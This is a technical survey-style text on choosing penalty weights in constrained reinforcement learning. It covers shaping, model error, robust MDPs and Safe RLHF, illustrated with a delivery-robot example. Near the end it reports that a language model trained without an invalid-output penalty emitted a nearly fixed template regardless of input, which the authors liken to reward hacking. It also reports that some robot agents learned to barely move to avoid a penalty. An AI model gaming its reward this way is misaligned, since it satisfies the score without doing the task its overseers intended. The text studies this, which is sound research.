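*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour. If safety is the only concern, the designer can use any of them. It also means that the designer can't infer values from the weights.

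Some of these equivalences hold in every environment. Rescaling all the weights is one example, and potential-based shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, is another. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode these additions, discounted, cancel except for −Φ of the first state, provided that the potential is 0 at the end. Every policy's value changes by the same amount.

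In the busy road example, suppose the clear road has potential 5 and the other states have 0. A robot that waits gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the road clears, then loses 5 when it crosses, which is also worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 after the discount. These cancel, so waiting compares with crossing at once exactly as before. If we treat the shaping reward as an extra term, its weight can therefore take any value without affecting safety.

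An ordinary hint, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, changes the ranking of policies. Knox and colleagues found such hints in 13 of the 19 driving publications. Of the eight they examined closely, none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best policies.

Other weights are equivalent only in one model. On the four routes, λ = 30 and λ = 140 lead to the same behaviour, but with the ring road they don't. The region contains both because it depends only on what an optimal agent does in the model, whereas a statement of values would also have to rank the alternatives in other models.

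Two rewards that agree closely can also train different agents. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model wrote rewards for a racing game. The researchers could adjust the weights of nearly all of these rewards, even those that had led to poor driving, to match a good reward almost perfectly on recorded trajectories. Agents retrained on the adjusted rewards could still perform worse than agents trained on the good reward.

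### Learning the reward from people

Instead of writing a limit, people can provide examples or judgements. Each approach needs something different to be true:

| Approach | What people provide | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safe weights | A cost and a limit | The limit is right, the terms and the model are adequate, and the agent is near-optimal |
| Weight fitting by questions | Comparisons of invented trips | The terms suffice and the answers are correct |
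| Reward learning from clips | Choices between recorded clips | People judge a clip by the reward inside it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | The demonstrator acts optimally |
| Inverse reward design | A reward written for known environments | The reward works in those environments |

Learning a reward from people's choices also often yields a region of possible rewards. Muslimani and colleagues turned their alignment score into a training objective for a reward model. They prove that if the person's choices contain no errors, then in the limit where the objective depends only on which clip scores higher, the best reward models are exactly those that rank every pair as the person did. The designer still has to choose one of these models or accept whichever one training produces.

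The condition about clips fails more easily than it may seem because, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. A clip that stops just before a success looks good even though it contains no reward, so the standard method gives the reward to the step before the success.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The agent leaves a common state, where the reward is 0, only after a long time. It then passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 to a goal with reward M, and returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state. Suppose that leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and that M is 200. A full cycle then yields 199 in about 102 steps, or 1.95 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is +10, staying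 there appears to yield 10 per step, while the cycle appears to yield 2.06. The agent therefore stays and actually receives −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method leads to this result when people compare single steps, for any M above about 1.01 with these numbers.

A designer can make the same mistake in a hand-written weighted sum by adding a term that rewards a means to the goal, such as being close to the customer's door. Safe weights would keep collisions within the limit, but the robot might still circle the door without delivering.

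In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues start from the problem that the ring road illustrates, which is that designers test a reward in the situations they have in mind and the agent later meets others. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context of the environment the designer wrote it for.

The robot's designer wrote λ = 30 with four routes in mind, and any λ between 25 and 150 would have led to the same route. The weight is therefore weak evidence about how bad a collision is. A cautious robot could consider this whole range when it first meets the ring road. The ring road's score could be as low as 12 − 0.12 × 150 = −6, while the main road's is never below 5, and no other route has a higher minimum. So the cautious robot would stay on the main road, although the reward as written favours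 the ring road.

To reason in this way, the robot needs the four-route model, which a weight of 30 alone does not contain. A designer who provides safe weights should therefore also provide the model, the cost and the limit.

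## What happens to safe weights when the model of the environment is wrong?

The model behind a set of safe weights is itself an estimate. A weight is safe because of how the routes' rewards and risks compare, so an error in any of these numbers can make it unsafe. Four kinds of error need different remedies:

- The model contains a wrong transition probability, such as the main road's collision risk.
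- The probabilities are right at first and change after deployment.
- The model merges states that differ, or leaves states out.
- The agent can't observe something that the model assumes it can see.

### A wrong collision probability

Suppose the designer chose λ = 30 believing that the main road's collision probability was 0.02, but it is actually 0.07. A robot that plans with the designer's model takes the main road and breaks the limit of 0.05. A robot that learns in the real city takes the shortcut, which has a collision probability of 0.10, because the main road scores 8 − 2.1 = 5.9 and the shortcut scores 7. Learning in the real city makes the robot more dangerous because the designer chose λ to favor a much safer main road over the shortcut.

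A robot that learns in the city becomes safe at a lower λ than one that plans with the old model. With the true number, the shortcut is optimal up to λ = 4/0.09 = 44.4. Above that, the back lane is optimal, although no λ made it optimal in the old model. The robot that learns in the city is therefore safe at every λ above 44.4, while the robot that plans with the old model keeps taking the main road at every λ from 25 to 150.

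| True risk on the main road | Choice of a robot that learns with λ = 30 | Safe penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | main road | above 25 |
| 0.04 | shortcut | above 33.3 |
| 0.05 | shortcut | above 40 |
| 0.051 | shortcut | above 48.8 |
| 0.07 | shortcut | above 44.4 |

At a true risk of 0.04, the main road still meets the limit, so a robot that kept its old policy would be safe. But the weight is unsafe, because a robot that learns with it takes the shortcut. The threshold is highest just above 0.05, where the main road is slightly too risky but still attractive.

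Overestimating a risk can also lead the designer to choose too small a penalty. If the designer puts the shortcut's collision probability at 0.20 when it is 0.10, the computed threshold falls from 25 to 2/0.18 = 11.1. A penalty of 15 then looks safe, but in the real city the shortcut has a higher expected return than the main road (8.5 versus 7.7). Rounding every risk up is therefore a cautious way to check a single route, but not to choose a penalty.

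### How errors add up over many steps

The robot makes only one decision per trip. Over longer episodes, small errors accumulate, and the standard bound on their effect is the simulation lemma. Take two models with the same states, actions and discount factor, and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and policy the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_T, summed over all next states, and the rewards by at most ε_R. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original result: the value of any policy in the two models differs by at most

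ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Moving 0.01 of probability from one next state to another changes two entries by 0.01 each, so ε_T is 0.02. With γ = 0.99 and no reward error, the bound is 99, which is nearly vacuous because no value can exceed 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the coefficient on the transition error is quadratic in 1/(1 − γ), which makes this error much more serious than the reward error.

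Part of the trouble is the original proof, which lets the models diverge by the same amount at every step until they have misplaced more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability on which the two models still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step, which gives the bound

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For ε_T = 0.02, the bound is about 50. It is tight because a simple pair of models reaches it. In one model the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1, and in the other it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with reward 0.

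The same bound applies to collisions. A collision that ends the episode incurs a one-time cost of 1, which is equivalent to a cost of 1 − γ at every step from then on. Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ shows that a model that misplaces 0.01 of probability per step can shift the discounted collision probability by 0.50, ten times the robot's limit. To keep the shift below 0.03, the gap between the main road's modelled risk and the limit, the error per step has to stay below about 0.0003.

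The lemma also bounds only the values of policies, so a small model error can still change which policy is optimal. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the wrong model loses at most twice the bound in the real one. With a weighted reward, this limits the loss in the weighted total, but the cost can still jump. At λ = 25.1, the main road's weighted total is only 0.008 higher than the shortcut's, so adding 0.0004 to the main road's collision probability makes the shortcut optimal. The weighted total hardly changes, but the collision probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

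A second version of the lemma, also in the survey, applies to a model fitted to data from one policy. Its bound grows with the difference between that policy and the one being evaluated. This is a problem when choosing weights, because new weights are meant to produce new policies. For example, new weights might send a robot down a back lane when its model was fitted only to data from the main road.

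### Requiring safety in every plausible model

One fix is to require a larger margin. Suppose the designer knows that the model's collision probability is off by at most e for every policy, and that the rewards are correct. A penalty λ is then safe in the real environment if every policy whose cost in the model is above d − e scores more than 2λe below the model's best policy. For the robot with e = 0.01, the shortcut's deficit of 0.08λ − 2 has to exceed 0.02λ, so any λ above 33.3 is enough. With e = 0.05, no λ meets the condition, because the shortcut's real collision probability might be only just over the limit and the detour's only just within it.

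If the designer has a list of plausible models instead, the safe weights are those that pass the two-pass check in every model. With a range of models, checking only the ends is not enough. For example, if the main road's risk lies between 0.02 and 0.07, a penalty of λ = 46 is safe at both ends. But at a risk of 0.051, the main road scores 5.65 and the back lane 5.54, so the robot takes the main road and breaks the limit. The penalty must be at least 50 to be safe over the whole range.

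A limit of zero is even harder to satisfy. For the robot to prefer the detour to the shortcut, the penalty λ has to exceed 5 divided by the shortcut's collision probability. If the designer knows only that this probability is at least 0.001, λ has to exceed 5,000 to guarantee that the robot takes the detour. If the probability could be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is guaranteed to work.

The published methods for sets of models look for policies, not weights. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, search for one policy that reaches a required value in every model of a finite set. The agent can't observe which model it is in, so it has to act the same way in all of them. The search combines two programs:

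1. A logic solver fixes part of a policy, and a model checker computes the best value that any completion of it could reach. If this is too low, the solver discards all the completions at once.
2. When a complete policy survives, the solver looks for a model in which it fails, adds this failure as a constraint and resumes the search.

The search ends with a policy that works in every model or a proof that none exists. It can take a long time because the problem is NP-hard. With a limit of 30 minutes per benchmark, the method solved 262 of 372 benchmarks. Of the 82 that required only robustness, it solved 43. An extended version of an existing tool also solved 43, and each solved 16 that the other did not. Another 112 benchmarks also required the policy to fit into a small decision tree. The method solved 77 of these, while a baseline that put the whole problem into one formula solved 24.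 In one example, an agent has to collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. The method found a five-node tree that uses the agent's 10% chance of slipping to the left to make it spiral over every cell.

*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) considers a continuous range of models and a limit on the worst-case probability of reaching an error state. The method assigns each action its worst-case probability of leading directly to an error state, and allows only policies for which these probabilities sum to at most the limit along every possible path. This is conservative because it ignores how likely each path is. Suppose a robot meets a bad junction on one trip in ten and collides there 30% of the time. Its risk is 0.03, which is within a limit of 0.05, but the method counts the full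 0.3 and rejects the policy.

### Agents that plan for the worst case

The agent itself can also allow for uncertainty. In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a range instead of a single value. A robust MDP allows more general sets of transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its total reward under the worst model in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that an optimal policy can still be deterministic and depend only on the current state if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest and the uncertainty about rewards is separate.

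Robust planning does not make an unsafe weight safe. If λ = 30 and the main road's risk lies between 0.02 and 0.07, a robot that plans for the worst case scores the main road at 5.9, using a risk of 0.07. It then takes the shortcut, whose risk is higher but known exactly.

The model with the lowest weighted total may not be the one with the highest collision probability. Suppose the main road is either congested, with a reward of 4 and a collision probability of 0.01, or clear, with a reward of 8 and a collision probability of 0.07. At λ = 30, the weighted totals are 3.7 and 5.9. Robust planning therefore evaluates the road using the congested case and ignores the clear case, where the collision probability exceeds the limit.

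*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that robust value iteration fails to find the optimal policy, even for a fixed λ, when the designer takes the worst case of the reward and of the cost separately. The duality results also no longer hold, because the worst-case model depends on the policy and the occupancy measures no longer form a convex set.

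*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a counterexample to strong duality in which the reward and the requirement have different worst-case models. An agent earns 1 for each step in its home state and must spend a minimum discounted total of time in another state. An attempt to leave home succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the reward is that leaving is easy, and the worst case for the requirement is that leaving is hard. The paper calculates a duality gap of 21/22 for a required total of 1 and γ = 0.5, but no policy can meet that requirement, since the most any policy can guarantee is 0.22. With a required total of 0.1, which is achievable, the same formulas give a gap of about 0.027, so strong duality still fails. The best policy that meets this requirement tries to leave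 home 42% of the time, and no weight on the requirement makes that policy optimal.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about duality, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* attributes the difference to the set of policies considered. The algorithm in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* doesn't use multipliers. It estimates the worst-case value of each requirement and improves any that the current policy violates. If the policy violates none, the algorithm improves the reward. It keeps the best policy that met every requirement. The guarantee includes an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set.

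### Learning the model from data

Data can shrink the set of plausible models. If the robot makes 59 trips on the main road without a collision, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.05, because at a risk of 0.05 the probability of 59 collision-free trips is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. If the true risk is 0.02, the robot completes 59 trips without a collision only 30% of the time, so the designer will usually need more trips. Choosing λ also requires a lower bound on the shortcut's risk, and the direct way to get one is to send the robot down the shortcut until it has had some collisions.

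Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, work from a fixed record of past behaviour. Their new policy departs from the old one only at state-action pairs that appear at least N times in the record. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most ζ worse than the old policy if N is

(32V²/(ζ(1 − γ)²)) · log(8|S|²|A|²/δ),

where V is the largest possible value and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 55 billion observations of each pair. Engelen and colleagues say that in practice people often set N by hand instead.

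Their remedy is to use known structure. If the same slip probability applies in many places, the algorithm can pool observations from all of them. It can also drop actions that no optimal policy takes. In their experiments, these two steps together cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. A designer who varies the weights would have to repeat the second step, because an action that is useless under one reward may be optimal under another.

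An agent can also collect the data itself. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents a method that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. The agent explores where some plausible dynamics would allow a high reward, but only uses policies that are safe under all of them. It stops exploring once the reward it can guarantee is close to the optimistic estimate. A single weighted reward doesn't allow this, because an optimistic estimate of the total would also be optimistic about the collision penalty.

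### Guarantees without a finite list of states

When a robot observes its environment through cameras, its possible states can't simply be listed and given probabilities. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a neural network to predict the next state and measure its errors on data held back from training. With 99 such errors, a new error is no larger than the 95th smallest with probability at least 0.95. They then compute which states a policy could reach over a fixed number of steps if prediction errors stay within this bound, and check that none is unsafe. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for one policy over a limited time, and it holds only if the new situations resemble the held-back data.

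Mallik and Žikelić's certificates don't need a finite state space either, because a proof only has to check their average change over one step. A supermartingale certificate is a non-negative function of the state that never rises on average as the system runs. If it starts at 0.05 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.05. But when they prove that a safe strategy exists for a whole region of parameters, the strategy may depend on the parameter values. A robot might then have to know the main road's true risk to follow it, whereas the policies of Heck and colleagues work without that knowledge.

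These methods find or certify policies or regions of transition parameters, but none of them returns reward weights. To certify reward weights, the certificate would have to cover every policy that is optimal under them, in every plausible model.

### When the environment changes after deployment

Suppose the main road's risk really is 0.02 when the robot starts work, and roadworks raise it to 0.07 a month later. A robot that keeps learning with λ = 30 switches to the shortcut, although nobody has changed its reward. If the robot instead kept the limit of 0.05 fixed and solved the constrained MDP again with the new risk, it would take the shortcut on 44% of trips and the back lane on the rest, earning 7.78 and staying within the limit.

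An uncertainty set chosen in advance protects against later changes that stay inside it. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* includes a test on a 4 × 6 grid where a short path to the target passes close to obstacles and a longer one avoids them. Every move worked as intended during training, but the agent could slip in the test environment. The standard constrained method learned the short path, which risks violating the safety constraint when the agent slips, while the robust method learned the longer path.

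Some penalties depend on the dynamics more than others. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising doomed states instead of the failure itself, but which states are doomed depends on the dynamics. A car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves its braking, it needs 20. A penalty on being too close to stop, based on the dry distance, then misses every position between 10 and 20 metres from the obstacle. A penalty on the collision itself still applies, but the sufficient penalty is larger because the time to failure doubles from 2 to 4 seconds. With ten actions per second, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it rises from 0.22 to 0.49 per step.

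The same problem affects constraints that an algorithm infers from demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that such methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failure states themselves. The recovered set depends on the demonstrator's system, so it may not be correct for another.

The evidence is mixed on whether a separate constraint transfers better than a reward. In gridworlds, *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) compares its method, which infers constraints, with an imitation baseline. The two did equally well with new goals, but the baseline became unsafe when the dynamics changed. The baseline imitates demonstrations, though, so the experiment doesn't test a reward with a well-chosen penalty. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement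 Learning* (2023) describes explicit safety constraints as essential for transferring learned rewards efficiently. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that building the constraint into the reward is simpler but can generalise less well.

### States the model merges

A model that is right on average can still give the wrong weights. Suppose half of all trips take place in rush hour. The shortcut then earns 14, because it avoids the traffic, and has a collision probability of 0.16. On other trips it earns 6 and has a collision probability of 0.04. The averages are 10 and 0.10, the same as in the model, and the main road's reward and collision probability are the same at all hours.

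A robot that knows the time can choose a different route in rush hour, an option the model leaves out. At λ = 30, the shortcut scores 14 − 4.8 = 9.2 in rush hour and the main road scores 7.4, so the robot takes the shortcut in rush hour and the main road otherwise. Its average collision probability is 0.09, well over the limit. The safe threshold for λ is 6/0.14 ≈ 42.9, not 25. Merging states this way is dangerous when the risky action earns the most reward at the times when it is most dangerous.

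### States the model leaves out

The ring road was missing from the four-route model, but the reward terms still described it correctly, so a λ above 40 was enough to handle it. Changing the weights does not address a harm that no reward term measures. Suppose a path across a building site earns 9 with a collision probability of 0.02, and a robot that uses it damages cables the designer never considered. The path scores 9 − 0.02λ, one point more than the main road at every λ. A penalty above 200 keeps the robot off the site, but only because the detour then scores higher than every route with any collision risk.

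The same holds for any number of weights, because no entry of the value vector counts the cables. The algorithms for safe weights can't help either, since they don't compare policies that pass through states the model omits.

Uncertainty sets don't fix this. Dimitrova et al. and Engelen et al. both assume that every model in the set allows the same transitions, so wider probability ranges change how likely these transitions are without adding new ones. A designer can add a state that stands for everything off the map and count entering it toward the safety limit. This works if the robot can tell when it has left the map and the model bounds how often each action takes it off the map.

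### States the agent cannot see

The model may contain the right states, but the agent may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose we add a bridge to the four routes. It earns 9, and its collision probability is 0 when dry and 0.5 when icy, which happens one day in five. A robot that can detect ice takes the bridge on dry days for any λ above 10. Even if it takes the shortcut on every icy day, its overall collision probability is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, so every λ above 10 is safe.

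If the ice sensor fails, the robot can't tell when the bridge is icy. The bridge's average collision probability is 0.10, the same as the shortcut's, and the bridge earns less. At λ = 12, the shortcut scores 8.8, the bridge 7.8 and the main road 7.76, so the robot takes the shortcut every day and breaks the limit. The safe threshold is 25 again. A designer therefore has to compute the weights for what the robot can observe, even when the model contains more information.

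When the agent cannot observe the state directly, the standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. The best policy generally needs memory, since a robot that slid on a bridge this morning should avoid it this afternoon. The agent can summarise its history as a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, but there can be infinitely many beliefs, so the exact algorithms for finite MDPs no longer apply.

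*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) looks for a finite-memory policy that keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a threshold. Existing online solvers mainly maximise discounted rewards and do not directly handle safety over unlimited time, so the method approximates the safety problem by a discounted-reward problem. Once the agent reaches a belief from which it can stay safe with certainty, it switches to a policy that does so. The reward only helps to find one policy, and the safety guarantee doesn't extend to every policy that maximises that reward.

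## Do learned agents do what the weights were chosen to make optimal policies do?

A safe weight guarantees that a policy satisfies the safety constraints only if the policy maximises the weighted reward exactly. Training produces a policy that falls short of the maximum, usually by an unknown amount. At λ = 30, the main road earns 0.4 more weighted reward than the shortcut, so a robot that ends training 0.4 short of the optimum may be taking the shortcut on every trip.

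### A margin for agents that fall short

Suppose the robot's weighted total can be up to ε = 0.5 below the best possible. For λ between 25 and 150, the main road is optimal and the shortcut's total is 0.08λ − 2 lower. If the robot takes the same route on every trip, it can't take the shortcut when λ > 31.25, because the gap is then more than 0.5. The tolerance condition of Banihashem and colleagues covers only policies that never randomise.

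A robot that takes the shortcut on a fraction q of its trips and the main road otherwise loses q(0.08λ − 2) compared with always taking the main road. If its shortfall can be up to 0.5, q can be as high as 0.5/(0.08λ − 2). The collision probability is 0.02 + 0.08q, which stays within 0.05 only if q is at most 0.375. So 0.08λ − 2 has to be at least 0.5/0.375 = 1.33, and λ has to be at least 41.7.

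| λ | Gap between main road and shortcut | Largest share of shortcut trips | Highest collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 35 | 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.07 |
| 41.7 | 1.33 | 37.5% | 0.05 |
| 60 | 2.8 | 17.9% | 0.034 |

The larger number applies to most trained agents, because many learning algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions and never settle on a single one.

The same calculation works in any finite MDP with one limit and a common discount factor. Pick a stricter limit d′ < d that some policy can meet. Let V′ be the best reward under that limit and λ′ its dual variable. By zero duality gap, every policy π satisfies

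V(π) − λ′C(π) ≤ V′ − λ′d′.

If π is within ε of the optimum at some λ above λ′, it also scores at least as much as the best policy under the stricter limit, minus ε:

V(π) − λC(π) ≥ V′ − λd′ − ε.

Subtracting gives (λ − λ′)(C(π) − d′) ≤ ε. The cost of π is therefore at most d′ + ε/(λ − λ′), and it stays within d whenever

λ ≥ λ′ + ε/(d − d′).

For the robot, d′ = 0.02 and λ′ = 25 give 25 + 0.5/0.03 = 41.7 again.

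Keeping ε small is hard. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates are off by at most e. Its action can be up to 2e worse than the best one at every step, for a total loss of at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 allow a loss of 2.

The shortfall can also grow with the penalty λ. If a robot learns collision probabilities from experience and is off by 0.01, its scores are off by 0.01λ. If the shortfall is 1% of λ, any penalty above about 37.5 keeps the robot within the limit. If it is 4% of λ, the penalty has to exceed 375. At 5% or more, no penalty is enough, because a policy at the limit counts as near-optimal whatever the penalty.

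### Fixed weights and adapted multipliers

An early experiment shows that the choice of weight matters for a trained agent. Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a 10 × 10 square to a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with a required probability of 0.999. Their algorithm raised an obstacle's multiplier whenever the agent hit it too often. After 40,000 iterations, the multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to go around, to 2.835, for a rectangle close to the goal.

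They then trained agents with one fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent never reached the required safety, even on average. With 2.835 it did, but it earned less than the agent with adapted multipliers. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it looks, since the obstacles don't need to share a weight. Training with the five final multipliers held fixed would have been a fairer comparison, but they did not report one. The adapted agent also ended up safer than required, whereas theory predicts that it would meet the constraint exactly.

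*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of how much a good weight depends on the task. It tested eight fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments and recorded, for each environment, the largest value up to which the agent kept at least 75% of the return it earned without a penalty. That value was 1 in a small grid world, 10 for a car that drives to a goal and for a running robot, and 30 for a point-shaped robot and a four-legged one. When the method adapted the multiplier during deployment, with no value fixed in advance, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the recorded value and then slowly declined.

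Training that adapts the multiplier λ can oscillate, and the policy violates its constraints when λ reacts too slowly, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The textbook describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), borrowed from control engineering, in which the multiplier responds to how fast the violation is changing as well as to its size. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also aims for stable learning, in the harder case where each state has its own multiplier.

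Singh and colleagues provide the best recent comparison of fixed and adapted weights, using their survival game. They trained agents with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on ethical violations, and compared them with agents trained under a constraint of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 expected violations per episode. Each agent trained for a billion steps, with three random seeds per setting.

In one version of the game, killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. Without any penalty, the agent scored 37.1 and killed in 95% of episodes. The penalty for each kill is 10 points before weighting, and Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. If the game score has weight 1, an optimal agent should keep killing at an ethical weight of 0.1, where the penalty is 1 point, and mostly stop at weights of 0.3 or more, where it is at least 3 points. As expected, the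 trained agent still killed in 76% of episodes at 0.1. The strictest weights brought violations close to zero and lowered the score to about 31.

Measured by average score and average violations, the weighted and constrained agents lie on the same curve. That is what the theory predicts for a limit on an average, and here trained networks bore it out. (It does not prove that either group was close to optimal, because both could fall short in the same way.)

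The two groups differ in how often they repeat a violation within an episode. The agent with a budget of 0.5 killed more than once in 1.3% of episodes, against 13.8% for the agent with weight 0.1. Part of this gap arises because the weighted agent scored one point higher and violated more often overall. In a second version of the game, where cutting too much wood is the violation, the constrained agent also did badly, violating more than once in 55% of episodes. One of the training runs in that version collapsed, so a single run is weak evidence about a weight.

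### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Developers now apply the same constrained objective to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to maximise the score of a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. In 2023 Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which scores harm separately. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the method, people compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for safety. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model from the safety comparisons. Developers then train the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit.

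In practice, training adjusts λ by dual ascent on the measured cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains that the method also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. That extra term, the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient β, changes which weights are safe. For a given λ there is now exactly one optimal policy, which gives answer y to prompt x with probability proportional to

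π₀(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ),

where π₀ is the reference model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this formula to reduce the search over all policies to a search over the single number λ.

With a single optimal policy there are no ties, so the optimal λ is itself a safe weight, unlike the delivery robot's 25. A margin is still needed, because a policy that falls ε short of the optimum can have an expected cost higher by up to C√(2ε/β), where C is the largest possible size of the cost. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.001 can raise the expected cost by up to 0.14.

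Much of the recent work concerns how to train λ and the model together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a framework that covers many of the existing methods, each of which alternates between improving the model and updating λ. It aims for convergence of the last iterate, which matters because developers release the last model rather than an average over training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead proposes a fixed penalty, which again raises the question of how large the penalty has to be.

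A limit on average cost is even looser in Safe RLHF than it is for collisions, because Safe RLHF costs can be negative. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the average is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0.

The cost is also a model's estimate. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Safe RLHF objective, and it takes its reward and cost scores from models that Dai and colleagues' project trained on its own preference data. When a fine-tuned model meets the limit, it does so according to the cost model's estimates. Whether people would agree depends on how accurate those estimates are for answers unlike the ones the cost model was trained on.

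### When training misses a better policy

Raising the weight on one reward term while the others stay fixed never lowers that term's expected total under an optimal policy. Trained agents don't always follow this rule. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two open language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), to turn text into diagrams of business processes.

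An automatic grader scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability and faithfulness to the text. The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the output was not a valid diagram. For each prompt, the training algorithm sampled four outputs and made the better ones more likely.

With equal weights, Llama's valid diagrams averaged 0.926 on syntax, but with 60% of the weight on syntax, they averaged 0.662. Extra weight on readability lowered readability from 0.934 to 0.813, and extra weight on faithfulness lowered faithfulness from 0.594 to 0.564. Qwen improved only on readability, which rose from 0.923 to 0.946 when given extra weight. Extra weight on syntax made no significant difference to Qwen's syntax, and extra weight on faithfulness lowered its faithfulness.

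These averages leave out invalid outputs, which the reward punishes. Multiplying each average by the share of valid outputs, and counting −1 for each invalid one, gives the mean reward on the 105 test descriptions. It is then possible to ask how the model trained with equal weights does on each of the other rewards:

| Reward with 60% of the weight on | Llama trained on this reward | Llama trained on equal weights | Qwen trained on this reward | Qwen trained on equal weights |
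|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Readability | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness | −0.40 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

In five of the six cases, the model trained on a different reward earns more under the targeted weights than the model trained on them, so the bad diagrams were not optimal under those weights. The same training method had found a much better policy when trained on other weights, but did not find it when trained on the targeted ones.

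Rombach and colleagues suggest that a reward dominated by one score gives a noisy signal when the four sampled outputs barely differ on that score. The table fits this explanation, but each setting was trained only once, and two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward gave Llama syntax scores about 0.06 apart. When they skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning on example diagrams, extra weight on faithfulness did raise Llama's faithfulness score, from 0.546 to 0.588.

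When trained without the −1 penalty for invalid output, Qwen produced nearly the same compact diagram regardless of the input text, with very high readability and mediocre syntax. Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking and blame the design of the reward. Their numbers also suggest that this template was not the best way to earn the reward without the penalty, since it scored about 0.75 and the model trained with the penalty would have scored about 0.76.

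Poor exploration produces a similar failure in robots. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, added a penalty for large movements to 15 simulated control tasks. An agent that hardly moves incurs almost no penalty, and with a penalty weight of 1, agents trained in the ordinary way often ended up hardly moving. On tasks such as spinning an object with a finger or making a two-legged figure run, they kept the penalty low but did not learn the task at all.

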